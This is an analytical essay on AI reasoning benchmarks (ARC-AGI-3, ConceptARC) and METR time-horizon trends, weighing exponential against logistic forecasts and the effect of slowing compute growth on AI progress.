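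The comparison with human efficiency also counts only moves and leaves out cost. ARC Prize spent $26,000 to run GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, or about $470 for each of the 55 games in the set. Human testers cost the foundation at most about $20 per game.

The results so far support the claim by Chollet and his colleagues that pretraining alone would not produce this kind of reasoning. But reasoning models are language models, and their results make it very hard to defend the broader skeptical claim that language models can't find new rules at all. People who expected scaling to solve ARC were right about the result, but mostly wrong about the method if they meant only larger pretraining runs. If they also meant reinforcement learning and inference compute, they were right about the method too.

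Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, found some vindication in GPT-6 Astra's success. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes the foundation's finding that the model wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each game, including the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. If the network learned to write these descriptions without anyone building the method in, the result supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful, but also Sutton's view that researchers don't need to design them. OpenAI hasn't explained enough about the system for outsiders to tell whether this happened, which Marcus finds disappointing.

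### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't prove that a model found the intended rule. In the invented puzzle above, "remove the two smallest objects" also turns the input into the output. That rule would fail on a new grid with a large object at the top and a tiny one in the middle.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happens. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles in the ARC format, each about a simple concept such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state a rule along with each answer, then judged by hand whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. In over 90% of the cases they examined, the stated rule matched the model's grid, so the rules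 are probably a fair guide to how the models solved the puzzles.

One of the real puzzles also requires removing the top and bottom objects. Claude stated that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number for their color, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The rule o3 gave, removing every object of the smallest size, didn't even fit the examples. In another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of the input. Claude found the values that occurred least often and picked the second smallest of them, which happened to be correct.

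When o3 received the puzzles as numbers and could run Python code, it got 76% of the grids right, slightly more than people did on their first attempts (73%). But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. People also saw the puzzles as colored pictures. People given rows of digits might start sorting them too, but nobody has tested this.

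When the models had to work from pictures, accuracy understated their capacity for abstraction instead. o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. It often found the rule but then produced the wrong grid, sometimes because it had misjudged the grid's size. Weak visual perception limits the range of problems on which a model can use its capacity for abstraction, even though it isn't itself a failure of abstraction.

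Models have improved quickly on ConceptARC. GPT-4 solved 25% of its puzzles in 2023 (*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*). But the puzzles have been public since then, so later models may have trained on them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by generating 1,600 new puzzles. Each has ten test grids, so a rule that is only nearly right is much less likely to get full marks.

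The best of the eight downloadable reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right, but no model solved all ten grids on as many as 24% of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B would have solved all ten on 63% of the puzzles if it had always gotten either all or none of a puzzle's grids right, and on only 1% if it had an equal and independent 63% chance on every grid. Its actual result was between these, so it seems to have found a sound rule for some puzzles and, for many others, either found only a partial rule or had trouble applying the right one. It scored 83% on puzzles about finding the center and 33% on counting puzzles.

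Mondorf and colleagues also examined how each network represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving, removing or recoloring an object, had similar representations even when the rules and scenes were very different. A lookup table wouldn't have this kind of abstraction. The representations were grouped much less by the concepts ConceptARC was designed around, such as containment.

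Nobody has published a similar study of the strongest models of late 2026, and the ones tested here are much weaker. The nearest evidence for the strongest models is ARC-AGI-3, where later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. A player relying on a rule that fits the first level by accident will usually waste moves by the fifth. The foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it probably wasn't relying on many such rules.

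### An open problem in mathematics

The most impressive reasoning by language models in 2026 was in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which at first did badly on ARC-AGI-3, proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network of points and lines that stays connected when any single line is removed has a collection of loops that together pass along every line exactly twice. The model had also beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, so its low ARC-AGI-3 scores puzzled OpenAI. The harness caused much of the shortfall, so the low scores are weak evidence that the model's reasoning is narrow.

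The model can't have memorized the proof, because none existed before. The result rules out the view that models only repeat what people have written. It is weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense, since the model had first been trained on a vast amount of mathematics. It also doesn't show how reliable such models are, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they fail to solve.

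### Work that nobody can check automatically

A program can check the answers in most tests of AI, including mathematical proofs and ARC grids. The newsletter Understanding AI makes a related criticism of the tasks behind METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Those tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while much human work is none of these.

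In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had also used human-rated conceptual arguments when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026).

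Yet models are improving at these tasks. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, so the bar must be well below what they would use themselves. Two grades a year apart are also much weaker evidence than a time horizon fitted to many tasks.

Other evaluations of AI's ability to do AI research had similar results. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Owen (2026) of Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reached the same conclusion from early results on a new test of innovation. But full automation is a very high standard, and a model that falls short of it could still reason well about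 most subjects.

### Naam's comparison with real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that test scores greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam compares two kinds of time horizon, both at 80% reliability. The first is converted from ECI benchmark scores into METR-style horizons. The second comes from figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how models perform on work done by the companies' own staff.

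For the best models on September 1, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models on both measures is fairer and reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as the internal ones. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or the benchmark trend would predict.

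One of the three objections Naam addresses is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. The benchmark horizons in his comparison are converted from that index, not measured on METR's tasks. Because horizons grow exponentially with the index, a small error in the conversion can become a large error in hours.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so those two companies' figures would understate what the best AI can do. Outsiders can't check this. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's. Even if Anthropic is ahead, its lead wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse at OpenAI than on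 benchmarks.

The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, could explain a large part of Naam's factor of 33. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, for instance because the data doesn't exist. Suppose this is true of 15% of tasks at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Quadrupling the odds of success, from even to 4 to 1, then requires tasks a fifth as long. On the usual logistic curve, quadrupling the odds again, to 16 to 1, reduces the task length by another factor of five. Impossible tasks would then explain a factor of five out of the 33, leaving a factor of about seven.

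Part of the remaining gap may come from how people measure task length. METR times testers who are often new to the material. An employee who knows the code would do the same job faster, so the task counts as fewer minutes when measured by the employee's time. Neither explanation accounts for a *growing* gap, because a constant share of impossible tasks or a constant difference in human speed would shorten the internal horizon by a constant factor without changing its growth rate. The slow growth from June to October is therefore Naam's most important finding, although it covers only four months at one company.

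### A widening gap or a delay?

Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, and one possible reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can score a proof within seconds, but the value of a research direction may take years to become clear. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work in a subject if pretraining has covered it well and their answers can be checked exactly. Marcus likewise suspected that GPT-6 Astra would do best on checkable work and have many problems with open-ended tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

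On the opposing view, open-ended work only lags behind. Mathematical research requires judgment about which approach to try, even though the final proof can be checked, and some of that judgment should carry over to other subjects. Models can also learn from human ratings where no program can score the work. The improvement in Claude Opus 5.5's test designs fits this view.

The two sides may be describing the same data. Suppose models have a horizon of 16 hours on checkable work and one hour on open-ended work, and both horizons double every four months, the rate Newsroom America reports from METR's original chart. Open-ended work is then 16 months behind. A year later, the horizons are 128 hours and 8 hours. The gap has grown from 15 hours to 120, though open-ended work is still 16 months behind.

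The views disagree about whether the ratio between the horizons, 16 in this example, stays constant or grows. Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest it is growing. METR's tasks can't yet provide a second estimate because no one has measured test design or philosophical judgment on a scale of hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

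## Can the data so far tell an exponential from a logistic curve?

The forecasts Naam criticizes assume that AI time horizons will keep doubling, at a steady or increasing rate. Skeptics answer that the growth so far may be the early part of a logistic curve. The equation for logistic growth shows why both curves can fit the same history.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

A logistic curve is a solution of

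dy/dt = ky(1 − y/K)

where y is the growing quantity, k is its growth rate at the start and K is the ceiling. Without the part in brackets, the equation would describe an exponential. The brackets act as a brake, which is very weak far below the ceiling. When y is 1% of K, the brake slows growth by 1%. At 10% of K it slows growth by 10%, and at the inflection point, halfway up, by half.

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and have the same k, which would double each of them every period if there were no ceiling. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other 10,000.

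| Doubling periods | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 99 | 6,210 | 16,384 |

After three periods the two quantities differ by about 7%, even though one has a ceiling 100 times as high as the other's. Someone whose measurements were off by 10% couldn't tell them apart. After ten periods they differ by a factor of ten.

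The first curve reaches its inflection point after 6.6 periods and the second after 13.3. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold therefore delays the slowdown by less than seven doublings, which is a little over two years for a quantity that doubles every four months.

### Fitted curves tend to level off too soon

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that S-shaped curves often fit past data very well but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. Data from before the inflection point give a good estimate of the growth rate k but almost no information about the ceiling K. The reverse is true of data from after it.

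One study simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case count as it grew. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one was always close to the date of the forecast. The study also found this bias in real forecasts. Analysts have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades while production kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

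Better data wouldn't always help. Sandberg and colleagues describe a case in which growth is exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling and only then starts to slow. Even perfect measurements taken before that point would contain no trace of the ceiling. Something similar can happen when a new technology spreads first among enthusiasts, because their interest may not show whether everyone else will want it.

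This weakens a common argument on each side. Exponential growth does eventually end in any process that depends on finite resources, but knowing that doesn't help predict whether it will slow in 2027 or 2060. Those who expect the trend to continue can point to an excellent exponential fit, but that doesn't rule out a ceiling just above the latest data point.

### How METR gets its trend

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The method has three steps.

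First, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the time taken by those who succeeded. If METR has no usable human times, it uses an estimate.

Second, each AI model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

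Here t is the task's length, p is the chance of success and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the length at which p is 50%. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t, so a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. This logistic curve describes how a single model's chance of success changes with task length, and has no bearing on whether progress over time is logistic.

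METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot corresponds to exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured many of the models.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
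|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the first three models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Time horizons have grown faster in recent years than over the whole period, whichever tasks METR uses. If they were following a logistic curve and nearing its ceiling, growth would be slowing. But the measured growth rate also depends on the tasks, and changing them cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

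In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. The new doubling time lies between the 131 and 89 days in the table, so it doesn't show whether growth has changed speed since 2024.

### A logistic curve through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is the most direct challenge to METR's exponential. It fits a logistic curve over release dates to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is June 6, 2025, so on this account growth had already begun to slow. Its mean squared error, in minutes, is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

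They call continued exponential growth plausible and don't claim to have shown that AI is levelling off. They say they want to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are.

They also propose a reason why progress might look exponential for years and then stop. In their second model, two abilities multiply:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning training, and "reasoning" is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Because the parts multiply, the horizon can keep rising after base ability has flattened, as long as reasoning improves. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on June 6, 2026. After that, the horizon would plateau unless there were another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

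A theorem in the paper describes what happens when n logistic curves multiply and their inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart. Before the first inflection point, the product grows like e^(nx), where x is time. Between the first and the last, it is roughly

exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²)

and after the last it has at most a factor of four left to grow. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a growth rate of about n − x/α in the middle stretch. In other words, each curve that levels off takes one unit away from the growth rate. With two curves, something that doubled every three months at first would double every six months once the first had levelled off, and would stop growing after the second.

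The theorem shows how a plateau could follow a long rise, but it fits METR's historical data badly, because the growth rate of such a product can only fall and horizons have grown faster since 2023. The fitted model avoids this problem because its formula includes a "1 +". The bracket stays close to 1 while reasoning is weak and climbs as reasoning improves, so growth can speed up.

### Minutes or logarithms?

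The gap between 27 and 340 is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on measuring errors in minutes. A mean squared error of 340 over 15 models is a total of about 5,100, which a 71-minute miss on a single model would produce by itself. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 173 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 81 to 411, so the estimate itself could easily be off by 71 minutes.

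Older models, by contrast, barely affect the fit. METR measured 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the fitted ceiling, which is twice the height of the inflection point, must be around 200 minutes. A curve with that ceiling and inflection date that also passes near GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give GPT-4 a horizon of a few seconds, while METR measured about five minutes. This error of roughly a factor of a hundred adds only about 2 to the mean squared error.

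METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. This suits the data better than fitting minutes, because the uncertainty in a horizon is also a factor, often about two in each direction. Minimizing squared errors in minutes would give the most weight to the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. Someone who cares only about the latest models could reasonably object to letting GPT-2's two-second horizon influence a forecast, but growth looks faster when METR leaves the old models out.

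Ge and colleagues also compared the curves in-sample, testing each on the same points they had used to fit it. A logistic curve has three adjustable constants, one more than an exponential, and is practically an exponential when its ceiling is very high. It can therefore always fit the points at least as well as an exponential by the same measure of error.

Ge and colleagues' two-part models show how much the fitting method matters. The version made of logistic curves had an error of 204 and a version made of exponentials had 2,875, which they count in favor of logistic growth. But the exponential version becomes METR's plain exponential if its reasoning term shrinks to zero, so it could have come close to that curve's error of 340. It did much worse because they fitted it to language models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to horizons in minutes. They acknowledge that these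 comparisons aren't fair and recommend judging the curves by how well they predict later language models.

### What later models showed

Models have since exceeded the ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the newest model in the sample, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone was weak evidence against the ceiling. By March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, 3.6 times the ceiling. When METR kept only the private tasks and corrected for errors in task lengths, the estimate was still above five hours.

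The two-part model did somewhat better because it allowed for more growth in reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 3, 2026, then flattened. An exponential that starts at 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every seven months reaches about six hours by that date. Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that months earlier, so both forecasts were too low.

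The original exponential also failed, because progress outpaced it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Its author had made forecasts on a similar basis and a month later thought them much too conservative. Forecasters who wanted to keep an exponential had to switch to a faster one fitted to recent models.

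Ge and colleagues made the kind of mistake that Sandberg's team warned about when they dated the inflection point to June 2025, close to the present. This doesn't refute their broader hypothesis, because anyone can refit a logistic curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point. But that flexibility also makes the hypothesis useless for predicting when growth will slow.

Others expected a slowdown without fitting a logistic curve. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. There was no clear sign of this by November. METR estimated that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

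### Four forecasts from one history

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) analyzed the data more carefully by using every model's result on every task instead of one horizon per model. The method is Bayesian, is related to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and treats a task's difficulty as depending partly on its length. Moss assumed four shapes for the growth of ability over time and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

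All four did about equally well. Their average forecasts for a 50% horizon were very different.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in the horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

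The longer threshold comes from forecasts of when AI could automate coding. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the range of dates Moss had assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about when that date would be.

A METR researcher replied that some of the four shapes probably wouldn't fit the earlier models, going back to GPT-2. Moss added those models, and the four fits were still nearly equal. However, leaving out individual results from a period and predicting them from the rest only tests how well a curve describes that period, not how well it would predict the next two years.

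Even the fastest of these forecasts may be too slow. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours when it came out in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from then, it would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work, in spring 2027. The November tasks differ from the ones Moss used, so the two sets of horizons may not match exactly.

Moss and METR also disagree about the length of task that models can do with 80% reliability. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 42 minutes and Moss's was about five minutes. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and Moss's method gives the hard ones more weight. A statistician who works with METR had already built another Bayesian version, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss uses two definitions of 80% reliability, and the choice between them moves the forecast dates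 by one to two years but doesn't show which of the four shapes is right.

### The slope is firmer than the end of the curve

METR acknowledges that its time horizons are rough estimates. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (January 2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. The researcher who wrote the note had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

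In a March note, METR (2026) tried many reasonable variations of the analysis. Opus 4.6 had sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, because the failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower and stretched it towards longer tasks. Removing the tasks whose descriptions are public also reduced the horizon, to about 7 hours.

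Few tasks determine the longest horizon estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but failed all of the two-to-four-hour ones. METR's fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes.

The human times are also noisy. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of about three of its best estimate of a task's true length. For lengths that researchers had only guessed, the factor was about four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes METR's data for listing 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

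The doubling time is much more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The longest of METR's tasks are also about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even fairly large errors have little effect on the long-run slope.

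A steady slope doesn't help much in finding a bend, however. Finding one depends on the newest models, whose horizons depend on the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

For example, METR's January figures were 121 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which implies a doubling about every five months. Suppose METR had overestimated how long the longest tasks take, and Opus 4.5's true horizon was 160 minutes while o3's figure was correct. The doubling time would then be about 18 months, and the chart would seem to show a plateau. An error in the other direction could hide a real plateau.

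By early 2026, the tests also had few tasks left that were hard for the leading models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update help with this problem, but timing people on tasks that take days or weeks is expensive and difficult.

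### Exponential growth in what?

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the second move is much harder, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The paper uses METR's results for 26 AI models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A model could therefore cross that range with only a small gain in ability.

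METR's method assumes a steady rise, so it misses this flat stretch. By coincidence, the error makes the chart only slightly less accurate as a record of ability. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results, they got almost exactly METR's published horizons.

They don't dispute the exponential trend, which METR finds without using release dates to calculate the horizons. But they warn that there may be other ranges among longer tasks where difficulty barely rises with length, or rises sharply. Horizons would grow quickly in the first kind of range and stall in the second, even if ability grew at a constant pace. A future plateau in the chart might therefore be caused by the tasks rather than by slower progress in the models.

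Their result also shows that whether progress is exponential depends on the unit. The same progress is exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in ability, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index rises linearly. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims of exponential improvement and claims that AI is hitting a wall both need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. No such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better.

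Horizons may also have no ceiling even if ability does. METR's January note mentions a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, because it could complete a task of any length that people can. Horizons would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, even if ability was levelling off. Forecasts are very sensitive to the strength of this effect. In the AI Futures forecasting model, changing the one parameter that controls it moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

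The trend also mainly covers software tasks. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly. Growth rates were similar across the subjects METR examined, which is some evidence of broad progress. However, none of those subjects tests whether a model can find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

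### How much warning would a slowdown give?

Suppose that horizons follow a logistic curve in hours and that METR could detect a one-fifth drop in their growth rate. The second assumption is generous, because METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days even though it draws on almost three years of models. If METR detects no slowdown, the term in brackets in the logistic equation is at least 0.8, so the current horizon is at most a fifth of the ceiling.

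On a logistic curve, the ratio y/(K − y) doubles every period all the way to the ceiling, K. The ratio is 1/4 when y is a fifth of K and 1 at the inflection point, so the inflection point is at least two doubling periods away, or about seven months at the November rate. To rule out an inflection point within the next three years, or ten doublings, METR would have to show that growth had slowed by less than 0.1%, which no conceivable set of tasks could measure.

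If growth starts to slow only late, as in Sandberg and colleagues' example, the early data would give no warning. S-curves are easier to forecast when the ceiling is known in advance. The share of households with a telephone can't exceed 100%, for instance, so the forecaster has one less number to estimate. Nobody knows a comparable limit for time horizons, and it is better to look for limits on the inputs to AI progress, starting with money and hardware.

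## How long can spending and hardware keep growing?

The first claim in the chain is that inputs will keep growing. Compute has had to grow exponentially to produce steady progress, because each halving of the excess loss takes another 50- to 90-fold increase in compute. Adding a fixed amount each year isn't enough, because the percentage increase shrinks. A company that adds 100,000 chips every year doubles its total in the second year but increases it by only 11% in the tenth.

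### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* how METR's trend depends on compute. They start from the assumption that a model's horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, and on a multiplier, A, for better algorithms:

Y = F(AC)

If A is 3, each operation does as much as three did with the older methods. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which use compute too. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of research:

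dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to E^λ/A^β. A's growth slows if it gets too far ahead of E and speeds up if it falls behind, so A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E.

Horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. This fits the first equation only if F is a power law, Y ∝ (AC)^γ. If training and experiments also take fixed shares of total research compute, then

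growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that horizons double about every seven months, the rate METR first reported.

If the growth rate of compute halves from fourfold to twofold a year, the doubling time doubles. Twofold growth is half the rate because compute then takes two years to quadruple instead of one. The table applies this rule to METR's original and November 2026 doubling times, assuming fourfold growth as the starting point for both.

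| Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time, if 7 months at fourfold growth | Doubling time, if 3.6 months at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5× | 10.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 2× | 14 months | 7.2 months |
| 1.49× | 24 months | 12.5 months |

The last row is roughly what better chips alone would supply if spending stayed flat.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

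A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the doublings they need happen after it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 21, a milestone two doublings away when the slowdown begins would arrive 28 months late, and one six doublings away would arrive seven years late.

### How far to trust the rule

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales over a roughly 10,000-fold range, with some levelling off at the top. When they allowed for the levelling off, the projected delays grew, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

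This check covers only the first equation. The second is harder to test because compute grew steadily throughout the period, so nobody could observe how fast algorithms would have improved without that growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of compute, halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to about 9.5 months, not 14.

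The main model also leaves out researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add them and find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. The larger omission is AI that does the research itself. They assume there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves algorithms ever faster without more hardware, and say the model holds only until one begins.

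Since 2025, horizons have grown faster relative to compute than the 2025 formula predicts. Under that formula, compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year for horizons to double every 3.6 months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on compute grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Even with cheaper chips, the amount of compute this buys grows only about sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI.

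Something else therefore raised progress per unit of compute, and reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. The central prediction is still untested, because compute growth hasn't slowed yet. If the rule holds around the new, faster rate, halving compute growth would only return horizons to doubling about every seven months, as they did originally.

### Hardware is growing more slowly than the leading companies

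The fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute comes mostly from higher spending. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold growth in compute. The growth in cost seems to have sped up, since *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

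Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training runs and warns that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. A developer who spends a year on one run risks finishing with methods that rivals have already replaced. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but that would cost more.

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than frontier training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

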